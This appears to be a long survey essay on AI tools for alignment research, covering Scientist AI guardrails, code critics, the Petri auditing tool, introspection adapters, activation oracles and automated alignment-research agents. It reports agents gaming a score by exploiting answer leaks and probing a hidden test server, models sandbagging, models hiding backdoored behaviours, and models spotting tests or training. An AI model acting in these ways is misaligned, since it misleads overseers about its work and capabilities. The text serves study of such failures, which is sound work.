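Two of their tests support different conclusions. In one, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, and it continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook, much as a base model would. In the other, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide whether it gets a task it likes or one that involves poisoning a city's water. The model has to continue the user's message by saying how the coin landed. It chose the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The preference held across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped heads and tails, while the base model typically stayed near 50%.

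This is good evidence for the complaint in *Cyborgism* that an assistant's preferences affect everything it produces, since here they affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. The Assistant's traits may have carried over to the other characters, or the model itself may have acquired preferences, and this evidence does not show which. Either would be a drawback for someone who wants an unbiased range of possibilities.

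### A predictor built for the purpose

A base model learns from text written by people with aims, so its user must always consider whose aims it is imitating. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed dealing with this during training. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without acting. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit developing it, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to affect the world. It wants to increase intelligence and limit the other two.

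Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the design in three stages in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The first separates facts from claims. If a builder claims in a brochure that a bridge is safe, the training data records who made the claim, where and when. The system has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. When asked about the bridge, it therefore gives its estimate, while a base model might repeat what brochures usually say. Similarly, the system treats a text in which someone wants power as a fact about that person to explain, and has no reason to imitate the text.

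In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability of a statement *y* given some context *x*:

$$Q(y\mid x)\approx P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

Here P₀ is the system's starting set of probabilities, Dₙ is the dataset of *n* labelled examples, and Pₙ is what an ideal reasoner would believe after learning from Dₙ. For hard questions, a second component proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor judges those too.

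Bengio and colleagues call for consequence invariance, meaning that training must never depend on what happens after the system gives an answer. RLHF violates this requirement because it rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. A Predictor trained without such rewards can forecast the effects of its answers but has no goal of causing any particular effect.

The third stage is a scaffold that proposes actions or answers, together with a guardrail that can block them. The Predictor estimates the probability of harm if the system goes ahead, *p*₁, and if it does nothing, *p*₀. The guardrail blocks the action when

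$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}>\alpha$$

where α is a threshold that people set. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch. If the patch would raise the chance of a serious failure from 0.1% to 1%, the left side is about 2.3, and a threshold of 2 would stop it. The system could then ask for human approval or fall back on something safer.

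LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as a formal safety case. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous behind its guardrail. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible Predictors do this, and nothing in training rewards it. As a rough illustration, if a deception needed 20 particular errors, each with an independent one in ten chance of occurring, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. But real errors may not be independent. A single misunderstanding of what counts as harm could cause all 20, so the strength of the proof depends heavily on its assumption that dangerous patterns are rare.

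The proof also leaves out misuse, honest mistakes and dangers that the data gives no reason to expect. Bengio and colleagues specify what the first stage must achieve but do not provide a finished method for it. This stage looks very difficult, since someone has to decide which of the world's sentences count as observations. The case is for a design, and there is no trained system yet to compare with a base model or an assistant.

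LawZero has also run experiments on existing models, though these are more relevant to whether a Scientist AI is needed than to whether it would work. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while they processed one sentence, then asked the models which sentence was affected. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances, randomly switching off parts of the network, is also a common training technique. The researchers say a model might be able to use such signals to recognise when it is being trained, which would matter if it had a reason to behave differently then.

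### Bottlenecks, control and loops

The most practical objection to cyborgism is that the human becomes the bottleneck. A commenter on *Cyborgism* doubted that it would speed up research by even 50%, citing John Wentworth's point that much of a tool's value lies in rare, difficult cases. By the formula in the OpenAI discussion, a 50% gain means saving a third of a researcher's time. Another reader replied that nobody knows how far better tools could push this limit. Kees and janus hoped mainly for new kinds of thinking, which measuring speed would not capture, but they offered little evidence that such kinds of thinking exist. The bottleneck also has a benefit, because requiring a person to approve every paragraph slows down anything harmful too.

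It is less clear that the person is really in control. Kees and janus define a cyborg as a system in which the human does all the steering, but janus, who guided one of the GPT-3 stories by selecting branches, described the nature of this control as mysterious. The story came to include an unplanned operating manual for a fictional "Loom of Time", which described the interface janus had been trying to imagine. Another user found that the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text disappeared. janus replied that seeing several continuations at once helps, because it shows how arbitrary each one is. Kees and janus accept that they need a better account of where a system's goals come from, and for now rely on the operator's judgement. They worry even more that their tools would speed up AI progress in general.

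A further objection is that a predictor in a loop behaves like an agent. If a scaffold repeatedly prompts a model for the next step of a plan and carries it out, the whole system pursues a goal even if the model does not. Kees and janus concede that making a system more useful tends to push it toward agency, and they compare this to improving a missile. Engineers can refine the missile's shape and aim, but wind and vibration still limit its accuracy unless they install a computer that lets it steer itself. Anyone with records of how a skilled operator uses Loom will be tempted to train a model to do the operator's part.

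Bengio and colleagues accept that people will build agents around their Predictor, and say that their guarantees do not rule this out. They propose putting the agency in code that people can read and checking each action with the guardrail. This is an improvement on an agent whose goals are hidden in its weights, provided the Predictor detects the harm an action would cause.

Even a predictor that takes no actions can affect what it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts a fall in a share price, which leads its users to sell and causes the fall. If the model takes its own influence into account, the most accurate forecast may be a self-fulfilling one. They suggest asking the model to predict what would happen if everyone ignored its forecast because of the result of a random draw. They are pessimistic about this approach, partly because other AI systems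 might still anticipate the forecast and act on it.

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes a slower loop. A chatbot finds a good way to explain a formula, people repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next model learns from those. Even if training consists only of predicting text, it then favours whatever earlier models spread successfully. Bengio and colleagues require consequence invariance, which would forbid letting the effects of one Predictor shape the selection of the next. This requirement is easy to meet with a single fixed dataset, but much harder for a developer who collects new data every year from a world that has been using the previous version.

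### Access to base models

janus mostly used davinci and code-davinci-002, base models that OpenAI made available to outside users. After releasing GPT-4, OpenAI offered its base version only to a limited group of researchers studying alignment or the effects of AI. Marks and colleagues could compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model because they work for the company that made it. Outsiders mostly depend on open families such as Llama, Olmo and Qwen, whose developers have released base versions, and these trail the best commercial systems.

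A newer base model also differs from GPT-3 as a simulator because its training data includes years of chatbot output. The 1% of AI authors in the example above is therefore probably too low for many kinds of text. A researcher who avoids assistants to get a wider range of answers may find that the base model predicts an assistant's answer when given a clear question in a tidy format.

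## The case for tools built for one task

A base model will continue any text, so a researcher has to judge each passage as it appears, usually with no correct answer to compare it with. A tool built for one task is easier to judge because it takes one kind of input and returns one kind of output. A code-review tool, for instance, takes a program and returns a list of suspected bugs. Its makers can plant bugs in working programs and count how many the tool finds to estimate how often it misses one before anyone relies on it. The researcher still decides which suspected bugs are real and what to do about them.

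Such a tool can also be cheap to build, because its makers start from an existing model and fine-tune it briefly or not at all. If it proves unreliable, a team can drop it without rebuilding everything else. The main doubt is whether tasks this clearly defined make up enough of alignment research to matter.

### Critics, from summaries to code

OpenAI's plan relied on people being able to evaluate AI-written research, and the company built critics to help them. Confirming a bug that somebody has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this idea on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They fine-tuned language models to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the model's summary places it in a medieval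 kingdom. The critique is that the story is set in a video game. A reader can confirm this in seconds, because the story ends by naming the king as "Minecraft Steve".

People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who worked alone. When human writers had deliberately made a summary misleading, people with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often. Larger models also wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticize.

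A second measurement was less encouraging. Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could explain what was wrong, and found no clear sign that explanation caught up as models grew. A large model may therefore detect that an answer is flawed without giving a reason the reviewer can check, so the reviewer would have to trust its judgment.

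McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to computer code two years later with CriticGPT. They needed difficult examples with known answers, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the team trained CriticGPT by RLHF, using a reward model fitted to these ratings. Without the planted bugs, raters agreed less often about which critique was better, and critics trained on those ratings did much worse.

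Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human contractors' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. By a rough extrapolation, an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining computation to catch as many planted bugs. This estimate is a strong argument for specialised training, although it is based on the same kind of bug that CriticGPT had trained on.

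The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless. In 24% of the cases where the critic raised a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the rating that much for only 6% of such answers.

CriticGPT's main weakness was that it invented problems. A critic that makes more claims finds more real bugs but also raises more false alarms. To control this, the team generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

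$$\text{reward model score}+\lambda\times\text{number of passages criticised}$$

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but contain more mistakes. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so leaving the final decision to a person helped. The gain for the people was more modest. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that reviewers with the critic outperformed those without it 60% of the time, when equal performance would give 50%.

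### What followed CriticGPT

CriticGPT saw one short piece of code at a time, which made it unsuitable for everyday engineering. OpenAI later trained a reviewer that can read a project's entire codebase and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they made it deliberately less thorough than it could be, because developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They wanted it to make comments that maximise

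$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{verification}}-P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each *C* is a cost. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment that is 80% likely to be right is worth 34 minutes on average. One that is 20% likely to be right costs the developer 14.

Developers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate is a useful measure of whether people find the tool worth using, but a developer can accept a wrong comment or dismiss a correct one. In a 2025 talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz described several comments that seemed wrong until an hour's investigation showed they were correct. Evidently, even an expert can need a long time to confirm a reported flaw in their own code.

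Trębacz and colleagues also found that one checker cannot serve every purpose. A checker that grades a model's code during training should catch as many errors as possible, and false alarms do little harm. A checker that comments on people's work has to be right most of the time and cope with unclear intentions. The team therefore treats these as separate tasks, which supports the case for fitting a tool to its job.

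However, the reviewer and the code writer are the same underlying model, so the writer might learn to produce code with flaws that its own review misses. OpenAI has no direct way to measure this. As a rough substitute, it compares how often developers act on the reviewer's comments about code written entirely by the model (46%) and code written by people (53%). Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is still similarly effective on both. They also found that cutting the reviewer's computing budget made its performance fall faster on the model's code.

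Other researchers have worked on how to train the critic. *Critique-RL* (2025) first rewards a critic for telling good answers from bad ones, then for giving feedback that helps another model improve its answer, while preserving the first skill. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has a weaker model criticise a stronger one, which would be valuable if people could trust only the weaker model. It keeps a critique for training only if the critique was relevant and the stronger model reached a correct answer after reading it. Checking the answer requires knowing the correct one, so the method suits crisp tasks much better than fuzzy ones.

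The method in *EnGRICH* (2026) may transfer better to fuzzy tasks. It extracts general criteria from critiques that people have written, then uses those criteria to reward a critic's reasoning on a much larger set of examples where people recorded only the outcome. The resulting critics did better on seven benchmarks, though the quality of the human criteria limits how well the method can work.

### Searching the literature

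A researcher can ask Elicit and similar tools a question in ordinary language, and they return relevant papers with a summary of each. The researcher can easily check the output by opening the papers. These tools are especially useful when two fields have different names for the same thing and a keyword search would fail.

One alignment researcher gave the example of infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when it cannot fully model its environment. Its developers had apparently derived from scratch a good deal of mathematics that already existed as imprecise probability. Another reader replied that infra-Bayesianism is significantly more general, but agreed that much of the mathematics alignment researchers need is already in the literature and that a tool for finding it would be very useful.

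Some reading tools are even narrower. ScholarPhi, for instance, shows readers the definition of a mathematical symbol where it appears in a paper. This saves a little effort many times a day, and readers can usually spot a mistake from the next line. Deciding whether to believe the paper is harder, as the early results on inoculation prompting showed.

### Petri, a general model with one job

Petri is a tool for testing how a language model behaves, and its narrowness comes entirely from the scaffold. Anthropic, which released it in October 2025, describes a process with the following steps:

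1. The researcher writes a short instruction in ordinary language, such as to find out how a model reacts when it discovers wrongdoing at its company.
2. A general model acting as the auditor plans a scenario. It writes the target model's instructions, invents tools for it to use and starts a conversation.
3. When the target uses one of the tools, the auditor makes up a result, such as the contents of an email. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
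4. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other kinds of bad behaviour.
5. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts and revises the instruction.

Without Petri, a researcher would have to write the fictional emails, build the environment, run the model and read every transcript. Petri reduces the hands-on work of testing an idea to only minutes, so researchers can test even ideas that will probably yield nothing. Anthropic's first trial used 111 instructions on 14 models.

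In one investigation from that release, Petri produced the transcripts and researchers chose the comparisons used to interpret them. Some models, when given powerful tools and a lot of freedom, tried to report their employer to outsiders. The researchers varied the scenario to find out why. The models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, or when the company's leaders were not involved. They sometimes tried to report "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. The researchers thought this suggested that the models were partly following a familiar kind of story rather than consistently trying to prevent harm.

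Petri's central problem is that target models can often tell they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make scenarios more realistic. Dish, an add-on for version 3.0, can run the target with the instructions and scaffold it has in real use. Anthropic has connected Petri to Bloom, which examines one chosen behaviour in more depth. It has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company would have more reason to trust the results. The AI Security Institute uses Petri to test whether models will sabotage AI research.

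Petri lacks one of the advantages of a single-task tool. Petri's users can count the judge's mistakes only on models in which somebody has planted a known behaviour, because nobody knows the correct score for an ordinary commercial model.

### Introspection adapters

Introspection adapters, small add-ons that make a model describe what it has learned, rely on planted behaviours throughout. Shenoy and colleagues built 682 models in eight categories. One model played down safety problems when asked about cars, and another introduced errors when asked to correct spelling. Because the team knew what each model had learned, it could train the adapter on correct descriptions. In a second stage, the team used pairs of accurate and inaccurate reports to train the adapter to prefer the accurate ones.

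The team then tried the adapter on models very different from those it was trained on. Nine of these had learned to comply with encoded harmful requests while behaving normally in plain English. Another model summarised the adapter's reports on each of the nine as five guesses. Over repeated runs, the correct answer appeared at least once for seven of them. The reports mentioned that the models no longer refused harmful requests, but never that this depended on a code.

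A harder case was a model with 52 learned habits, all serving a hidden aim of getting high scores from a reward model. The model's answers revealed 16 of the habits with the adapter and two without it. They never revealed the aim, so researchers still had to work it out from the habits.

The last test involved two models that deliberately performed below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Ten earlier methods had failed to detect it reliably. The adapter reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about these models, but also in 15.8% of those about comparable models that did not sandbag. If one model in ten sandbags, one such report raises the probability that a given model does so from 10% to about 19%, which is high enough to justify a closer look but far too low to conclude that the model is sandbagging.

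Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are common, especially in models with no planted behaviour, where the adapter tends to invent examples drawn from its own training. The method is also expensive because it requires hundreds of specially trained models. Once trained, the adapter can quickly examine many new versions of the same original model, so the expense is easier to justify for a company that fine-tunes one model repeatedly. The adapter helped an auditing agent identify 59% of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

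### How an activation oracle reads a model

Unlike an introspection adapter, which changes the model it examines, an activation oracle reads the target model's activations without changing it. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. They contain information that may never appear in the model's answer, but people cannot read them directly.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has registered that a film review is positive. The researcher runs the review through the model and saves the activations for three tokens at layer 18. The prompt for the oracle gives the layer number, then three question marks as placeholders, then the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, a program adds one saved activation to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder. Karvonen and colleagues use the formula

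$$\mathbf{h}'_i=\mathbf{h}_i+\lVert\mathbf{h}_i\rVert\cdot\frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_i\rVert}$$

Here **v**ᵢ is the saved activation, **h**ᵢ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder *i*, and **h**′ᵢ is the result. The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Dividing **v**ᵢ by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by the length of **h**ᵢ makes the two vectors equal in length. If the saved activation has a length of 200 and the oracle's own has a length of 50, the formula shrinks the saved one to 50 before adding it. The oracle can then accept activations of very different lengths without a separate adjustment for each source.

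An untrained model does not know what to do with these additions. Karvonen and colleagues taught it with three kinds of data:

- In one dataset, a model has received instructions such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about those instructions from the model's activations.
- Seven existing classification datasets supply yes-or-no questions, for example whether a statement is true.
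- In the third task, the oracle receives activations from between one and 20 consecutive tokens and predicts the words that came before or after them. This needs no human labels, so researchers can produce as much of it as they like from any collection of text.

Together these made about a million examples. A small academic group can afford the training, which took 10 hours on a single high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters and the equivalent of 90 hours on a newer chip for one with 70 billion.

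The team ran its main tests on models that conceal information. Twenty of them had each learned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle received activations from prompts that did not contain the word and named it correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of interpreting activations. Another model received hidden instructions in encoded form and followed them without mentioning them. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

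Both comparisons are with other methods that look inside the model. Methods that work from the outside can be much simpler, such as making the model continue a message that begins "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat the best outside method on only two of the three secret-keeping tasks (the exception was working out the user's gender). It was more convenient, though, because it needed just one question, while earlier methods required a procedure designed for each task.

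The oracle was still wrong about the secret word nearly four times out of five. It also wasn't trained to express doubt, so it usually answered whether or not it had good grounds. It doesn't explain how it reaches its answers, so a researcher who wants to understand the mechanism behind a behaviour needs other methods.

### Narrow jobs and varied training

Earlier researchers had trained models to read activations for one purpose, such as describing what a model believes about its user. Karvonen and colleagues asked whether an oracle works better when trained on one dataset or on several. They compared an untrained model, one trained only on questions about instructions, one that also learned the yes-or-no questions, and one trained on the full mixture. Across 12 combinations of model and test, the full mixture gave the best result in ten and was within the margin of error of the best in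 the other two.

The full mixture also contained more examples, which could explain the improvement. To check, the team trained two oracles on 400,000 examples each, one with the text-prediction task and one without. The oracle with the more varied training did better on most tests, even though it saw fewer direct questions and answers. Increasing the mixture to a million examples improved the results again, so both variety and quantity helped.

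On all three secret-keeping tasks, the narrowly trained oracle performed within the margin of error of the best earlier methods for looking inside a model. But it was sensitive to details of training. With the best learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, it scored 91% on the gender task, and with the second best it scored 65%. Varied training did not help in every case. When Claude Haiku 3.5 served as the oracle and had to recover facts about fictional people, all the versions performed about equally well.

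Introspection adapters show a similar pattern. When Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of behaviour categories in training from one to seven, the rate of correct reports about new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, whose models were much less familiar, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and did not improve with more.

These results support building a tool for one task but training it on several datasets. A plausible reason is that a model trained on one dataset can do well by learning its peculiarities, whereas several datasets share little except the skill the researchers want.

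### Repairs to activation oracles

Researchers who tried activation oracles found them frustrating to use. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) worked on two common complaints: oracles invented details, and they gave answers too vague to prove wrong. Oracles are also difficult to test because of text inversion. An oracle might reconstruct the original words from the activations and answer from those, in which case a researcher could have learned as much by reading the text.

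The team's most effective change was to the questions used in training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of the target model's reasoning in two. Claude then wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. On a new set of tests called AObench, where guessing scores zero, this change alone raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310.

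They also trained the oracle on text written by the target model instead of web pages, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the added activation in the formula above. With all four changes, the score reached 0.435. A separate score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues describe the oracle as much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable, and say it still often invents things.

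Researchers can reduce this problem without new training by asking the same question ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight of the ten responses agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% for a single answer to 94.3%, but it produced an answer in only 19.4% of cases. For many research purposes that is a worthwhile tradeoff, since a tool that rarely answers but is nearly always right when it does is easier to work with than one that is right half the time.

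Bauer and colleagues expected further training on narrow tasks to improve the oracle. They tested the specially trained oracles on difficult questions about models' reasoning and compared the results with those of linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that answers one fixed question by multiplying each number in an activation by a learned weight and adding up the results. The oracles consistently matched the probes but never clearly beat them.

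A probe is therefore the better choice for a researcher with a fixed question and enough labelled examples, because it is just as accurate and uses far less compute. An oracle is more useful for open questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning. Even for these questions, Bauer and colleagues note that reading the model's written reasoning often gives the same insight. In one early comparison, a model that saw the text instead of the activations did about as well as the oracle, though they do not consider this strong evidence.

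### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that most people who set out to build AI tools for the field would build the wrong ones. He compared them to founders who start a company to make products for biology labs but have never done lab work. He guessed that even if these founders interviewed many biologists, their inexperience would make them about a tenth as likely to make something highly useful. He also suspected that many people building tools for alignment were trying to avoid the field's hardest problems, such as deception or a system whose values shift as it modifies itself.

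Several of his examples concern tools that work as intended but save time on steps that were not holding him up. He already had plenty of random ideas, so a program that generated more would not help. A coding assistant would help only a little, because programming an experiment took him hours or days, while working out which experiment would be useful took weeks or months. If choosing an experiment takes 20 working days and programming it takes two, a tool that does all the programming instantly raises output by only 10%. A theorem prover could show that his definitions did not support the result he wanted, but not how close they were.

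Like the critics of cyborgism, Wentworth thought that even a well-designed tool could help only so much while a person still did most of the important thinking. Google search is very useful, but it did not make research 100 times faster. He thought a tool could plausibly double the speed of the slowest steps in research on hard alignment problems and, on an optimistic view, make them five to ten times faster. He thought it would be easier to speed up writing or coding by that much.

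Jacques Thibodeau, who was building such tools and had released a collection of alignment texts for the purpose, mostly agreed that tool builders need experience in alignment research. He had spent six months away from tool building to do that research and doubted that this was enough. He planned to keep doing both, so that he could learn what to build from his own difficulties and would always have at least one user. He also proposed imagining how someone might eventually solve alignment and working backwards to the tools that would speed up the crucial steps. He aimed higher than Wentworth, for at least a tenfold gain or help with particular breakthroughs, but had not decided when to give up if neither came.

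Another reader thought Wentworth's factor of ten was too harsh, and put the loss from inexperience at 30% to 80%. They were also sceptical of large gains, and suggested that anyone who says a tool has tripled their output should ask whether they would get as much done in three hours with it as in nine hours without it. Few products pass this test, and most of those that come closest, such as search engines and word processors, were not made for one field.

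Wentworth's point about experience applies less to the tools in this section than to many others, because people who study model internals and audit models built the oracles and adapters for their own work. His point about the human limit still applies, because a researcher needs time to investigate an adapter's report of sandbagging or an oracle's guess at a secret word. Leike's account suggests that programming took up much more of the week in research that consists largely of running experiments than it did for Wentworth, so the same coding assistant could be worth far more to one researcher than to another.

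While training new researchers, Wentworth had noticed that much of their skill lay in what they kept in mind as they worked, such as a concrete example behind a piece of algebra or the likely confusion of a reader. He suggested tools that would display these things on a screen, to free some of the researcher's memory and make the skill easier to teach. He advised building the first version for a few specific people and changing it until they became much more productive. Thibodeau replied that this was exactly the kind of tool he had in mind.

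## The case for general agents as researchers

Wentworth spent far longer choosing experiments than programming them. Supporters of general agents would give both jobs to the agent. They argue that research consists largely of using the results of one experiment to choose the next, so a system that can choose should do better than one that waits for instructions. Two Anthropic studies in 2026 tried this on real alignment problems. The agents did very well, but the studies used problems where a program could score their work.

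### Why choosing helps

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. A "tool AI" of this kind would calculate which action best served some purpose and display the result, whereas an agent would also take the action. Karnofsky thought such a tool might help so much with AI safety that it would make existing theoretical work on the subject irrelevant.

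The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. One is that a person who must approve every step slows the process down and may eventually make it worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, the human partners' errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

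The other reason, which bears more directly on research, is that a learner makes faster progress if it can decide what to look at. Suppose a model starts to misbehave once the share of bad examples in its training data passes some threshold, and a team wants to find that threshold to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, which leaves about 1,000 candidate values. The team needs to train only ten models if it tests the midpoint, uses the result to rule out half the values, and repeats this with the remaining half, whereas a plan fixed in advance would require a model at nearly every value.

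Real experiments are noisier than this, but the advantage often remains. A trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the observations a fixed trial would need. Gwern finds similar gains at every level of machine learning, from choosing which examples to train on to designing the network itself. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, but became superhuman only after it played against itself and could explore positions not found in human games.

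Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. The agent can decline to act and report its answer, which does as well as the tool, and it can do better where acting helps. This requires enough data for the agent to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough horizon for it to benefit from exploration. The drawbacks include harder engineering and often much more computation for training.

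The conditions matter a lot in research, where one experiment can take a week and an agent with poor judgement can exhaust its budget before its choices improve. The comparison with tools also leaves out the person using the tool, who already chooses adaptively by reading each result before picking the next experiment. The case for agents therefore depends on whether they choose well enough, and cheaply enough, to replace that person.

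### An open problem with a score

Wen and colleagues tested this in April 2026 on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future system that has more knowledge than they do. The weak model makes mistakes when it labels the training data, and a strong model that copies the labels faithfully will learn those mistakes too. Ideally, the strong model would use the labels to infer the task and rely on its own knowledge for the rest.

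The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the score the student would reach if it trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 65% right after training on the teacher's labels has recovered 5 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.25.

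The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer one with 4 billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23.

The team then started nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own sandbox and some helper code for training models. The agents could read each other's findings on a shared forum and download each other's code, but they had no access to the correct answers. To test a method, an agent sent the student's predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. Each agent began with a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data.

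After five days, in which the agents worked a combined 800 hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. In the example above, that would be the difference between a student with 64.6% accuracy and one with 79.4%. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

### One of the agents' methods

A method called EM Posterior reached 0.78. It treats each of the teacher's labels as evidence to weigh against the student's own opinion:

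1. Before any training, the program asks the student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the two replies. The average answer gives the student's opinion, and the spread shows how stable it is.
2. The program estimates how often the teacher errs on examples of each kind, based on features such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student agrees.
3. Bayes' rule combines the two into a probability that each reply is the better one.
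4. The student trains on these probabilities. Its improved opinions then replace the original ones, and the program repeats the calculation and the training.

Suppose the student's own view is that reply A is better with a probability of 70%, but the teacher says B. On examples like this, the teacher says B 80% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The probability that B really is better is

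$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.4\times0.7}=\frac{0.24}{0.52}\approx46\%$$

Simple training on the teacher's labels would have taught the student to answer B, but here the student learns that the question is close, with A slightly favoured.

Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as simple and intuitive, though a few seemed alien to them. Overlap Density, one of the stranger ideas, scored 0.75. It keeps only the half of the training examples whose teacher labels best fit the way the student already organises the data internally. For instance, it is more likely to keep an example if the examples that the student represents most similarly have the same label. The researchers had expected several of the successful directions to fail.

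### How far the methods travelled

The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. That makes results on other data more informative than the 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which was still about double what the human-tuned methods achieved. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate on code.

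The team also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the untrained model's weak preferences between the replies in the production data. In the example above, a student with no preference would start at 50%, and the same calculation would give B a probability of 67%. The method would therefore keep the teacher's label, whether or not it was right. The team tried only one simple way of asking for the model's preference, so a better one might make the method work. But this was the only attempt to use an agent's idea in production training, and it produced no measurable benefit.

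### Gaming the score

The agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some spotted patterns in the data that gave away the answers, so neither the teacher nor the student was needed. In mathematics, for example, the most common answer to a question was usually correct. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best, or worked out some of the hidden answers from changes in the server's score.

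On the coding task, agents wrote tests for the programs and ran them, as an engineer would to find out whether a program worked. This counted as cheating only because the exercise was meant to represent tasks that people can't check this way, and the score didn't reflect that purpose.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught using them and patched the environment, but the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten for hundreds of hours of work. Some of the shortcuts in mathematics and code passed a test on data from a different source. Wen and colleagues conclude that other researchers should test the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

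Anthropic stresses that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation and that the result does not mean its models are general-purpose alignment scientists. Few alignment problems can be scored with a single objective number.

### Ten failures with public benchmarks

In August, Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another author of the April study, joined Chen Yueh-Han to try the approach on faults that developers already try to fix. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* covers ten of them, including deception, flattery, privacy violations and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. An important limit is that all ten are "well-characterized", meaning that researchers already know about them and have benchmarks for them.

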